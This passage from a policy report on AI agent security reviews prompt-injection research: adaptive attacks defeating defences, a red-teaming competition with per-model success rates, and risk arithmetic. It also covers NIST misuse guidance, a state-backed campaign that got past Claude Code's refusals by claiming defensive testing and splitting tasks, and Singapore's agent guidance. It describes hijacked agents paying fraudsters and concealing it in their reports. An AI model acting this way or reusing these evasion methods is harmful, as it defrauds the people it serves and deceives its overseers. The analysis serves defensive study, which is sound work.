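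Some defences only change the prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. Two of these held the success rate of AgentDojo's stock attacks to as low as 1%, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Training on a fixed collection of attacks did no better, and the success rate against Meta's SecAlign model rose from 2% to 96% under adaptive attack. Three of the four filters let through over 90% of attacks, and the fourth let through 71%. Another defence runs the model twice and compares its actions. Attacks generated by a program with no information about this defence succeeded 76% of the time, rising to 95% when the program had information about how it worked.

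Nasr and colleagues tested the defences under harsh conditions. They put no tight limit on the attacker's computing budget, and their program could see how confident each filter was that it had found an attack. The fraudster emailing the purchasing assistant would not see that score. But security researchers normally judge a defence by the strongest attacker it might face, and people did even better than the program. On a selected set of cases, the program succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one human competitor succeeded in every case.

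### What the "over 90%" figure supports

According to the Technology Policy Institute, the two think tanks that cited this figure to CAISI were the Foundation for American Innovation and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They used it to argue that a model's refusal should not count as a security control. The figure covers jailbreaks as well as prompt injection, but only two of the 12 defences mainly targeted jailbreaks, so leaving those out hardly changes the result.

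The study supports the think tanks' argument. However, the researchers chose particular defences, several of them built on small or older models, and attacked each one until it broke, so the study does not show that a current model fails nine times in ten. The researchers also warn against using their rates to compare defences.

Perplexity, the Frontier Model Forum, Elastic and CrowdStrike also said that agents need at least one fixed layer of enforcement outside the model. All 12 defences in the study depend on some model reacting correctly to hostile text, and none is a rule in ordinary software or a design like CaMeL. The results are therefore a good reason not to rely on models alone, but they do not show how well a fixed layer would work. The argument for a fixed layer is mainly logical, since a fixed rule gives the same answer however persuasive the hostile text is.

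### A public competition against 13 models

The security company Gray Swan organised a much larger test in late 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute and several model developers. It offered $40,000 in prizes for hijacking agents in simulated settings, where the agents used business tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. CAISI helped design the analysis and published its own account, *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

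In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final message gave no hint of it. The purchasing assistant, for example, would have to pay the fraudster and then report nothing unusual about the week's invoices. Software checked whether the agent had taken the action, and a language model scored the message.

The 464 participants made 271,588 attack attempts, not counting duplicates, and 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

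The gap between models supports the developers who told CAISI that training helps. General ability explained little of the gap, so a company buying an agent can't assume that the most capable model is the safest. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Chinese model Kimi K2 had similar scores on a test of difficult science questions, but attackers succeeded against Gemini nearly twice as often. Dziemian and colleagues think the model's family and training matter more. CAISI had also found in its own tests that DeepSeek's models were easier to hijack than leading US ones.

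Attackers hijacked Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios. Successes against each model accumulated at a roughly steady rate, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas. When Dziemian and colleagues tested the other models with the attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, the attacks worked between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks that had beaten only weak models rarely worked on strong ones. One group of nearly identical attacks worked on nine models and in 21 scenarios.

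Because of these shared weaknesses, using one model to check another may protect a company less than it expects. If a filter misses 10% of attacks and the main model falls for 10%, only 1% would get past both if their failures were independent. The figure could be much higher if both models read the same email and the same wording fools them. A checker that never receives the email avoids part of this problem.

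Several of the developers whose models were tested also sponsored the competition and supplied co-authors. The organisers hid the models' names from participants, which made it harder to favour one company. The sponsors also had little to gain from the finding that every model failed.

### Results for 2026 models

The competition has continued with newer models and scenarios. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, lists further rounds through August 2026. Developers now also report their scores on Gray Swan's tests when they release a model, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 5 in July. Schneier on Security quoted those figures in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released in September, reports results from OpenAI's own automated attacker. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), a November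 preprint, tested five models on attacks against the compliance documents they produce.

| Model | Who ran or published the test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's benchmark, published by Anthropic | 0.2% in one attempt, 2.0% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Same | 0.5% in one attempt, 5.5% within 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Same | 5.9% within 15 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Same | 16.5% within 15 |
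| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Same | 20.0% within 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | OpenAI, with its own automated attacker | 0.21% per query |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | *When the Spec Sheet Lies* | 10.7% on average |

The rates for Opus 5 and Astra look similar, but they can't be used to judge which model is safer because they come from different attacks. OpenAI's figure corresponds to a rise in resistance from 96.23% to 99.79%, or about one-eighteenth as many failures. However, OpenAI also uses its automated attacker to train its models. Nasr and colleagues note that in earlier work on image models, only training that kept generating new attacks gave meaningful protection, and only against the kinds of attack it generated. Astra's training resembles that approach, so the improvement is probably real, but outside testers would need to check how well it carries over to attackers who think differently.

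Anthropic also reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent across 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The result is impressive, but 129 scenarios is a small sample for estimating how often rare events occur. If the scenarios were a random sample of attacks, zero successes would still be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level. The same article notes OpenAI's admission in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

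In the compliance tests, the success of attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 depended heavily on their type. Attempts to override its instructions never succeeded, and attempts to extract data succeeded 2% of the time. The average success rate was 10.7%, so some other types of attack must have succeeded considerably more often. The same tests included three small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and attacks on these had average success rates above 83%.

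A model can also pass a test for the wrong reason. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) argues that tests should include harmless instructions, since a model may accept an injected instruction as genuine and refuse it only because the action looks dangerous. Such a model would offer little protection against a fraudster's instruction to pay an $18,400 invoice, which looks like ordinary work. The paper tested four versions of Gemini, with Google's protections outside the model switched off, and several open-weight models. Even the most robust model remained vulnerable to the strongest attacks.

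The evidence so far supports Anthropic's statement to CAISI that no model will ever be perfectly robust, though no set of tests could prove this for all future models. It also supports developers' claims that models are improving. On Gray Swan's benchmark, Opus 5 had fewer than half as many failures as the previous version.

### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

A fraudster whose email fails can send another. If every attempt has the same chance of success, *p*, and no attempt affects another, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a 1% success rate and 100 attempts, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

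Real results usually differ from the formula's predictions. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results for one, ten and 100 attempts from a Gray Swan test that used very strong attacks. The table compares those results, CAISI's and the more recent ones with the predictions.

| Test | Success in one attempt | Number of attempts | Formula predicts | Testers measured |
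|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five goals | 57% | 25 | almost 100% | 80% |
| Gray Swan, Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Gray Swan, Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Gray Swan, Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Gray Swan, Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The measured figures are lower in every row, most likely because an average combines easy and hard cases. For example, an attack that always works in one scenario out of 100 and never works in the other 99 has an average success rate of 1%, however often the attacker repeats it. Putting the average into the formula gives too high an answer whenever the odds differ between cases but stay fixed within each one.

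If the attacker learns from failed attempts, the formula can give too low a result instead. Each failed email may reveal something about what the assistant accepts, so the hundredth attempt could be much more likely to succeed than the first. The adaptive attacks on published defences worked this way. The fraudster can also drop the hard cases and concentrate on companies where earlier attempts nearly succeeded.

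Attacks on different companies may also succeed or fail together. If 1,000 companies each had an independent 1% chance of falling for an email, about ten would lose money. If they all used the same model with the same settings, the email might fool almost none or almost all of them. The average loss could be the same in both cases, but an insurer covering all 1,000 would face a much greater risk in the second.

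Defenders can also limit how many useful attempts an attacker gets. A company that blocks a sender after the first detected attack, or phones a supplier to check an email claiming new bank details, may stop the fraudster before a later attempt succeeds. This helps only if someone notices the failed attempts, so a log of rejected instructions is worth keeping even when no money has been lost.

### Why a benchmark rate is not the risk to a company

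In the purchasing assistant example, the agent receives ten fraudulent emails a month. If each had a 0.2% chance of success, the formula gives a 21% chance of at least one false payment in a year. At $18,400 per false payment, the average yearly loss would be about $4,400. If fraudsters sent 100 such emails a month, the chance of at least one false payment in a year would rise to 91%. The company cannot get the right number of emails to use from a benchmark, and fraudsters may send more once they learn that the company lets an agent pay invoices.

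The 0.2% is also uncertain, because a rate measured in one test may not apply to another attacker. Claude Opus 4.5 had a rate of 0.5% in the public competition, where many attempts came from inexperienced participants. The same model had a rate of 2.5% when the organisers tried a collection of attacks that had already succeeded against at least one model. In Gray Swan's test with very strong attacks, its rate was 4.7% for one attempt and 63% for 100.

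Some features of the competition made hijacking easier than it would be in practice. Participants saw the agent's conversation so far and knew which action they had to cause. A fraudster would normally have to guess both. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn, not a measure of how often real attacks succeed. Most of the models also ran without step-by-step reasoning. When the organisers tested Kimi K2 both ways on the collected attacks, 35% succeeded without reasoning and 30% with it.

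Other features of the competition also lowered the rates. Attacks did not count if the agent caused harm and then mentioned it. The more robust models took the harmful action in roughly 1% to 3% of attempts, and only about a quarter to a half of those cases also passed the check on the final message. Requiring concealment is a sensible way to study hidden attacks, but the company would lose $18,400 even if the assistant reported the payment afterwards. The competition also excluded attacks that develop over several exchanges, such as one in which a fraudster builds trust for weeks before changing the bank details.

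The measured success rate of attacks can depend on how success is defined. *INFUSE* (2026), an October benchmark covering many kinds of agent task, scored its attack runs in two ways. A language model classified 19.6% of them as having compromised the agent, while a set of fixed checks classified 15.4% that way. Neither figure is obviously correct, since fixed checks can miss an unusual kind of harm and a model can misclassify what happened. Models almost never refused outright, so a company could not rely on refusals to detect an attack under way.

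A model is also only part of a product. Researchers often switch off outside protections to study the model itself, but a customer would normally have them on. A test of the whole system could therefore find a lower rate of successful attacks, or a higher one if the company had connected the agent carelessly. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a three-week contest in which participants attack agents as companies deploy them. The contest's results should be more useful to buyers than scores for models alone, though each company would still need to test its own permissions.

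This evidence supports a request that several respondents made to CAISI. Google asked for benchmarks designed for agents, and Li and colleagues asked for security benchmarks that adapt as attackers do. Outsiders have trouble supplying these. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* notes that most researchers who build adaptive attackers keep the code private for fear of misuse, so others can't rerun the same attack when a new model appears. The only such attack the paper could reproduce rarely succeeded, even against older models. A public body with confidential access to the attacks could repeat the tests without publishing the attacks, and CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute already receive the competition's full data.

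### Princeton's case for reliability standards

According to the Technology Policy Institute, Princeton researchers told CAISI that unreliability is a security problem in its own right, and they want standard ways to evaluate it. They argue that critical infrastructure needs 99.9% to 99.999% reliability, which today's agents do not achieve.

If the purchasing assistant handled 10,000 emails a month and the two percentages referred to emails handled correctly, 99.9% would allow ten mistakes a month and 99.999% about one every ten months. Ten mistakes a month might be acceptable when a company is filing delivery notes, but not when an electricity network is opening switches.

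A single percentage also leaves out much of what an operator needs to know. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) draws on older safety-critical fields to divide reliability into four parts:

- **Consistency** is whether an agent does the same thing when it repeats a task under the same conditions. The assistant should not pay an invoice on one run and reject it on the next.
- **Robustness** is how well it copes when conditions change, such as when a supplier sends a badly scanned invoice.
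- **Predictability** is whether it can recognise when it is likely to fail, so that it can pass the invoice to a clerk.
- **Safety** is how serious the consequences are when it does fail.

The paper argues that more capable agents are not automatically more reliable, so testers have to measure reliability separately. The competition results were similar for resistance to attack. The fourth part is especially useful for deciding on permissions, because it separates how often an agent fails from how much harm each failure does. An assistant with a 1% error rate might be acceptable for sorting invoices but not for changing bank details.

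Reliability standards would not replace adversarial tests, because an attacker chooses when the agent fails. Suppose an agent handled 99.999% of emails correctly and failed only when an email contained one unusual phrase. Ordinary suppliers might use that phrase once in 100,000 emails, but a fraudster who discovered it could put it in every email they sent.

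## Misuse of agents by their own users

A fraudster could have an agent write those emails and keep changing the wording until one worked. CAISI largely left this kind of misuse out of its January 2026 request. It did not want "feedback on the misuse of AI agent systems to carry out cyberattacks" unless the respondent tied it directly to the security of agents. It listed a separate NIST draft, AI 800-1, as guidance on that subject.

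Some misuse fits neither consultation. If a clerk gets the purchasing assistant to pay a shell company, the misuse is probably too small for AI 800-1, which is about serious threats to public safety and national security. It also fits CAISI's request poorly, because nobody has attacked the agent.

### NIST's draft guidance on misuse

AI 800-1 first appeared in July 2024 as NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). A dual-use foundation model is a large general-purpose model that is, or could easily become, very good at tasks that seriously threaten security or public safety. The US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, took comments until 9 September, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024). NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* reports that more than 70 experts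 from industry, universities and civil society responded. The institute released a longer second draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), on 15 January 2025 and took comments until 15 March.

Both drafts are voluntary and mainly address the companies that develop models. Before training a model, a developer should list who might misuse it and how, and plan safeguards. It should protect the model from theft, measure what it can do, and have testers try to get past the safeguards. After release, it should watch for misuse and publish reports on how it manages the risk.

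NIST wants developers to estimate only the harm a model makes possible beyond what criminals can already do with existing tools. In its worked example, a model automates a task that takes up 20% of an attacker's time. Each attack then takes 80% as long, so the attacker can attempt 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as many. If such attacks already cost victims $40 million a year, the model would add about $10 million a year. NIST cautions that the real effect is unlikely to be so simple. The figure could be lower if later targets are harder to break into, or higher if quicker attacks tempt more people.

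The two drafts differ in several ways:

| Subject | First draft, July 2024 | Second draft, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable risk | Set a threshold for each threat, above which the risk is unacceptable | Match safeguards to expected capabilities, weighing costs and benefits |
| A planned release that is too risky | Consider modifying, delaying or cancelling it | Consider modifying or delaying it |
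| Organisations other than the developer | Mentioned, but not the focus | Suggested steps for eight groups, including cloud providers, app stores and users |
| Cyberattacks | One example of misuse | An appendix on assessing and reducing the risk |

The second draft is more detailed but less demanding about thresholds. Outsiders can hold a company to a threshold it publishes in advance much more easily than to a promise to weigh costs and benefits. The second draft still advises developers to adjust or halt work on a sensitive model when the risk of theft rises.

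The AI Alliance, which promotes open AI development, claims that NIST adopted many of its recommendations. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, says in its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) that several of the changes match its earlier feedback. These claims don't show that either group caused the changes, since others may have asked for the same ones. The trade association SIIA wanted NIST to label practices "aspirational" where no technical guidance existed. NIST instead added a note acknowledging that current science may not allow developers to meet every objective fully.

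ITIF's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), from the think tank's Center for Data Innovation, asked NIST to address misuse that spreads through networks of agents. This request seems to have had less effect, since the second draft's appendix on cyberattacks discusses agents mainly as a way to automate several steps of an attack.

AI 800-1 was still a draft when CAISI cited its second version in the January 2026 request, ten months after comments on that version had closed. The change of administration may partly explain the delay. Five days after NIST released the second draft, President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for such guidance.

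### Why the user's intentions change the safeguards

Many of the external limits that respondents recommended to CAISI are in software that the agent's operator controls, so they don't help when the operator is the attacker. A company that fears manipulation will restrict its agent's permissions and keep logs, but a fraudster who uses an agent to attack others will approve every action, grant every permission and delete the logs.

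A dishonest clerk who uses an employer's purchasing assistant to add a fake supplier is easier to stop than a fraudster who uses an agent to send scam emails, because the assistant belongs to the employer. The employer can require a second person to approve each new supplier, whatever the clerk tells the assistant. The fraudster has no employer to impose such a rule, so the model's provider may be the only company able to intervene before the emails reach their targets.

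### Whom each safeguard would stop

**Refusal training** teaches a model to decline harmful requests, which stops people who ask openly and give up when refused. NIST describes how attackers can get around it by presenting a phishing email as ordinary business outreach, posing as a developer who wants to fix the code they plan to attack, or asking for harmless-looking pieces of a program and combining them. A model strict enough to refuse all of these requests would also refuse many legitimate requests from salespeople and programmers.

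**User verification** means the provider checks who its customers are. It would deter fraudsters who need to remain anonymous and make it harder for banned users to open new accounts. It would not stop the clerk, whose identity is genuine, or a hacker who has stolen a verified account.

**Tiered access** gives vetted users capabilities that others don't get. For example, anyone might be able to ask a model to explain a known software flaw, while only an approved security firm could have it search for new ones. This would stop criminals who need the strongest capabilities and can't pass the vetting, but not a fraudster who needs only a convincing email to accompany a false invoice.

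**Account monitoring** can reveal a pattern that no single request would show. One email to a supplier's customer looks innocent, but a thousand sent in an afternoon, all announcing new bank details, look suspicious. NIST suggests that providers scan with inexpensive automated tools first and have people review the results, which also protects privacy because staff read fewer conversations. Monitoring works best against persistent users, but a provider may detect them only after they have done some harm. Monitoring may also flag security researchers, whose work can look much like an attack.

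Sharing threat information is useful against people who move between providers. If one provider bans a fraudster and tells its competitors what to look for, they are more likely to recognise the same operation. NIST's second draft recommends sharing verified reports of misuse with other developers and incident databases.

In a filing to CAISI, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, urges the cybersecurity agency CISA to launch a national centre for sharing information on AI threats, which the White House had already proposed (Siskind, Shea and Chernin, 2026, *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*). The think tank wants reports to cover the chain of consequences as well as the technical signs of an attack. A report on the false invoice would then explain how the email led to a payment and which check failed. This would help another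 company more than the fraudster's email address, which the fraudster can change in a minute.

Siskind and colleagues also want MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, expanded to cover how attackers might use agents. They therefore support work on misuse, although the request they were answering mostly excluded it.

### A spying campaign that used Claude Code

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that attackers had used Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic believed that the Chinese state sponsored the attackers, who succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80–90% of the work and that people made only a few important decisions in each operation.

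The attackers got past Claude's refusal training by telling Claude that it worked for a legitimate security firm carrying out defensive tests. They split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. NIST had described very similar disguises in its second draft ten months earlier.

Anthropic detected suspicious activity in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it investigated, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Monitoring detected misuse that refusal training had failed to prevent, though too late to stop every break-in. Claude's mistakes also hindered the attackers, because it sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret.

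These details come from a report by Anthropic, which had an interest in showing that its monitoring worked. But the company also made the embarrassing admission that spies had used its product successfully. The case can't show how many similar campaigns providers miss.

### Who should have the strongest tools

Defenders often need to do the same things as attackers. Someone has to find a software flaw before anyone can fix it, and a company testing whether its purchasing assistant would accept a false invoice has to write one. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (April 2026), a plan for cyber defence, acknowledges that the capabilities that help defenders also help attackers work on a larger scale.

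OpenAI wants to give these cyber capabilities to many defenders, with more access for those it has better reason to trust. *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (OpenAI, 2026) explains this principle and announces the first organisations in the company's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, including open-source security teams, vulnerability researchers and large companies. In August, OpenAI extended access to its most advanced cyber models to security firms that can build them into their own products and services (OpenAI, *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, 2026).

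Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026) notes that Anthropic has been more cautious than OpenAI. TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders* reports that Anthropic does not plan to make its Claude Mythos Preview model generally available. Both companies restrict their most capable cyber models, so they disagree mainly about how many defenders should get access and how soon.

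The argument for wider access is that attackers already have useful tools. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, says that even capable mid-tier models can give malicious groups a meaningful advantage. If she is right, withholding the best models from defenders leaves them worse off, while many criminals still have useful tools. But vetting users of the best models does not prevent crimes that a mid-tier model can support. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in wider access, since approved defenders are potential customers.

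Wider access also creates more accounts for attackers to steal. OpenAI's plan would reach small hospitals, schools and water utilities partly through managed security providers, which run security for many clients. This seems sensible, because a rural hospital is unlikely to have staff who can use such a model. TechInformed points out that relying on these providers also shifts more of the oversight risk to them. An attacker who took over one provider's account might gain a powerful model and a way into hundreds of clients' systems.

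Another proposal, from NIST, is that developers could give defenders a head start by releasing a model with strong hacking abilities to verified organisations first, so that these organisations can fix flaws before attackers find them. NIST also warns that companies are often slow to install fixes, and that many older systems can no longer receive them. A 60-day head start, for example, would help a bank that installs updates within two weeks, but would leave a hospital scanner whose maker no longer updates it as exposed as before.

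Vetting may also exclude useful people. Siskind and colleagues take no position on tiered access, but they want the government to run bug bounties, which pay outside researchers for finding flaws. They argue that no internal team can match thousands of independent researchers. Many of these researchers have no large employer to vouch for them, so an access programme designed around companies could leave them with weaker tools than the criminals they compete with. NIST's draft partly addresses this by advising developers to give vetted outside researchers versions of a model with fewer safeguards, and to promise not to sue or ban researchers who act in good faith.

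All of these schemes depend on a provider that can refuse or withdraw access. Anyone can run a downloadable model on their own computers, where its developer can't verify users or monitor accounts. Users can also retrain the model to stop refusing requests. If the spies who used Claude Code had used a downloaded model instead, Anthropic would have had no activity to detect.

NIST's second draft suggests that developers offer a new model through their own service to learn how people use it before deciding whether to let the public download it. It also suggests using training methods that make refusals harder to remove, and working with the sites that host models to deal with versions intended for misuse. But once many people have downloaded a model, the developer has very limited options for withdrawing it.

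The value of tiered access therefore depends on how far the best downloadable models trail the restricted ones at a particular task. If they are two years behind at finding software flaws, vetting could give defenders a long head start. Restricted models probably no longer have any lead at writing fraudulent emails. NIST's focus on additional harm is useful here because it concerns what a criminal could do with a restricted model but not with a free one.

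### One consultation or two

The best reason for separate consultations is that different people have the information. Model providers find misuse in their account records, while the companies that deploy agents know more about permissions, payment systems and what their staff will tolerate. Guidance on misuse also often reduces the user's control, which guidance on manipulation usually increases. CAISI's request was already long, and questions about cyberattacks would have lengthened it further.

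Confidentiality is a weaker reason for a separate process. Such a process could in principle protect sensitive accounts of misuse better than a public docket. But NIST warned that it might have to release the comments on AI 800-1 under the Freedom of Information Act, so the AI 800-1 consultation offered little more confidentiality than CAISI's.

The argument against treating misuse and manipulation separately is strongest when one person's agent attacks another's. If a fraudster's agent fools a company's purchasing assistant, the fraudster's model provider would call this misuse, and the company would call it manipulation. The provider might be able to see every email the fraudster's agent wrote, but only the companies that received them would know which ones worked.

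Siskind and colleagues report that some agents already in use have injected instructions into other agents, making them delete their own accounts or run financial schemes. They cite a news article for this and do not say whether users told the attacking agents to do it. The attacks were misuse only if users did, but the targeted agents would need the same protection either way.

Safeguards against one threat can weaken defences against another. If providers train models to refuse every request to write a prompt injection, they may stop some careless fraudsters, but they will also make it harder for a company to test its own purchasing assistant against such attacks. That company might not respond to a consultation that covers only misuse.

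Respondents to CAISI's request could partly address this overlap under a question about agents' dealings with other agents. NIST has also covered both subjects in one consultation. Its draft Cyber AI Profile, open for comment until 30 January 2026, deals with securing AI systems, using AI for defence and stopping attacks that use AI.

Separate guidance still makes sense, because a company setting up a purchasing assistant doesn't need a chapter on how model developers should vet their customers. Separate incident reporting is harder to defend, because if the fraudster's provider reports a banned account to one body and the company reports a false payment to another, neither body may realise that the reports describe the same fraud.

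## Draft and final guidance compared: Singapore, the UK and ETSI

An agency can invite comments and then publish what it had planned anyway. Where both a draft and a final text exist, outsiders can compare the changes with what respondents wanted. Guidance from the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) is the most relevant case because it is specifically about agents. The UK consulted on a code for all kinds of AI systems and then took it to ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, which turned it into a European standard.

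### How to tell whether a comment made a difference

A comparison of draft and final guidance has to start with what the draft contained. Suppose a draft tells companies to keep human oversight of an agent's payments, and a trade association asks for more detail. If the final version says a clerk should phone the supplier before any payment to a new account, the association may claim to have influenced it. That claim is fairly strong if the association suggested the phone call, but much weaker if it only asked for detail, as many respondents do. The claim has no basis if the draft already recommended the call on another page.

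Even a specific match between a respondent's suggestion and a change in the final guidance does not prove influence. Another respondent may have suggested the same thing, officials may have already planned the change, or a well-publicised fraud may have persuaded them after the draft was published. The agency's stated reasons are usually the best evidence, but it may overstate respondents' influence to make its consultation look worthwhile.

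Comparing the draft with the final text doesn't reveal some kinds of influence. A company that helped write the draft gave its views before the public saw the text. A respondent can also successfully defend a passage that others want removed, which leaves that passage the same in both texts.

### How Singapore's method works

CSA's addendum supplements its *Guidelines and Companion Guide on Securing AI Systems*, which it published in October 2024. The guidelines set out principles for "system owners", the organisations responsible for an AI system, and the companion guide suggests practical controls. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the addendum keeps two of their principles, which are to consider security throughout a system's life and to start with a risk assessment. It then adds four steps to that assessment for agents:

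1. Assess how much autonomy the system has.
2. Model the threats, to find the points in its workflows where security risks might occur.
3. Identify the risks that come with each of the agent's capabilities.
4. Choose additional controls for those risks.

One of CSA's examples is an automated system for taking on new clients. Suppose a bank has such a system. One agent reads the applicant's passport and payslips, a second assigns a risk rating, and a third opens the account. A fraudster uploads a payslip containing a hidden instruction to treat the applicant as already verified.

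The bank would first ask whether the system opens accounts itself or only recommends a decision to an employee. If it opens them itself, the hidden text could do harm before anyone reads the file. The bank would then draw the workflow, from the uploaded document to the new account, and mark where an outsider could interfere. The upload is an obvious place. Another is the step from the risk rating to opening the account, where a false rating would take effect.

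Next, the bank would list what each agent can do. The first agent reads files from strangers, so an attacker can inject instructions through them. If the second can search existing customers' records, an attacker might get it to reveal them. The third can open an account in a false name. Based on this list, the bank could remove the second agent's access to records it doesn't need, and have ordinary software check the applicant's identity against an outside register before the third agent can act.

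The draft also introduced **taint tracing**, a technique from ordinary software security. Programmers mark data from an untrusted source as tainted, and the mark spreads to anything the program calculates from it. If tainted data reaches a sensitive operation without passing a check, they have found a weakness. In the bank's system, the payslip, the first agent's summary of it and the rating based on that summary are all tainted.

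Taint tracing is harder with agents than with most software, where a programmer can follow a single value from a web form to a database. A language model works on its whole prompt at once, so after it has read a tainted document, any part of its output might be tainted too. A bank that traced taint strictly would flag almost every step after the upload. CaMeL, a research design, reduces the problem by using separate models for planning and for reading outside documents, but most companies do not build their agents that way.

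The threat modelling can help even a company that can't change its agent. Baker McKenzie notes that organisations renting an agent as an online service can use it to raise specific concerns with the vendor. For example, a company that rents a purchasing assistant could ask whether the software checks account numbers against supplier records before paying. That would get a more useful answer than asking whether the product is secure.

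The final addendum names two main risks, "rogue actions" and the disclosure of sensitive data. Like the Frontier Model Forum, it defines rogue actions broadly, to include any unintended or harmful task an agent performs. The assistant that splits an invoice to avoid the signature rule would therefore count, although CSA does not otherwise set out to cover AI safety. Like CAISI's request, the addendum leaves out the use of AI for cyberattacks and scams.

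### What stayed the same in Singapore

CSA opened the consultation on 22 October 2025, closed it on 31 December, and published the final version on 17 June 2026. It kept the main design. When it released the draft, CSA described a method of mapping workflows to find weaknesses, a set of controls for each stage of a system's life, and worked examples on coding assistants, client onboarding and fraud detection. CSA's *Securing Agentic AI* (2026), the web page that accompanies the final version, describes all three in almost the same words.

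The addendum's status did not change either. The draft was an informational supplement with no mandatory measures, and the measures in the final version are also voluntary. CSA accepts that some may not suit every organisation.

The four steps in the risk assessment, which Baker McKenzie calls additions, are additions to the 2024 guidelines, not necessarily to the consultation draft. At least part of this approach was already in the draft, since *Request for Comment Response* (2025), from the security company CrowdStrike, welcomed the draft's focus on agents' capabilities. Any effect the comments had is therefore more likely to be in the details than in the overall approach.

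### What the American Chamber asked for

The American Chamber of Commerce in Singapore, which represents nearly 650 companies, sent its comments the day before the deadline. Its *Response to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) Public Consultation* (2025) contains ten numbered points, about half of which are praise. The Chamber particularly liked that the addendum was not mandatory.

Its first requests were about taint tracing. It asked how companies should detect tainted flows and follow them through a system's life without building expensive new systems, how important this work was compared with other controls, and how to decide which sources to trust and which operations are critical. These are sensible questions because taint can spread quickly through an agent. The bank needs some way to separate tainted operations that matter, such as opening an account, from those that don't,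 such as greeting the customer.

AmChamSG also asked about human oversight. The draft included a threat called "Overwhelming Human in the Loop", from a list by OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues software weaknesses. In this threat, an attacker gives reviewers so many decisions that they stop checking properly. The draft's answer was "ensuring adequate human oversight". AmChamSG wanted CSA to explain what "adequate" means when an action can't be undone, and how people can oversee agents that make decisions much faster than humans can. Anthropic's experiment, in which testers rejected fewer than one in seven dangerous commands, suggests that the word needs explaining. AmChamSG also proposed regular penetration tests, in which hired testers try to break into a system, especially after a new version.

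The Chamber's other requests would connect the addendum to rules that companies already follow. It suggested relying on existing supply chain policies and on data classification, which means labelling information by how sensitive it is. For personal data, it wanted the addendum either to align with existing cybersecurity certifications or to explain how the risks differ for agents. It also asked CSA to cite ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI.

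The table sets these requests beside Baker McKenzie's account of the final version.

| What the Chamber wanted | What Baker McKenzie reports in the final version | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No mandatory measures | Measures are voluntary | Kept from the draft |
| Regular penetration tests, especially after changes | Organisations should re-evaluate risks and controls periodically and after significant changes | Partly adopted at most |
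| An explanation of "adequate" human oversight | Human oversight is among the controls | No sign of adoption |
| Practical help with tainted flows | Threat modelling finds the risky points in a workflow | No sign of adoption |
| Use of supply chain policies and data classification | Supply chain security is among the controls | No clear change, since the draft already had a supply chain policy |
| More guidance on personal data | Disclosure of sensitive data is one of two main risks | Unclear |
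| A reference to ISO 42001 | No mention | No sign of adoption |

CSA may still have adopted suggestions that show "no sign of adoption", because Baker McKenzie's summary is short and could have left out small changes, such as a one-line reference to ISO 42001 or an example explaining "adequate". The one partial match is also weak evidence that the Chamber influenced CSA. Reviewing security after a major change is common advice, so CSA could have included it without prompting, and a review does not have to involve a penetration test.

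The Chamber wants specific measures for taint tracing and specific guidance on oversight, but it also warns against "overly prescriptive mandates" and resource-intensive systems. CSA could satisfy both concerns with optional examples. A bank might learn more from one worked example of when an employee must approve a new account than from a general definition of adequate oversight.

### Whether CSA explained its decisions

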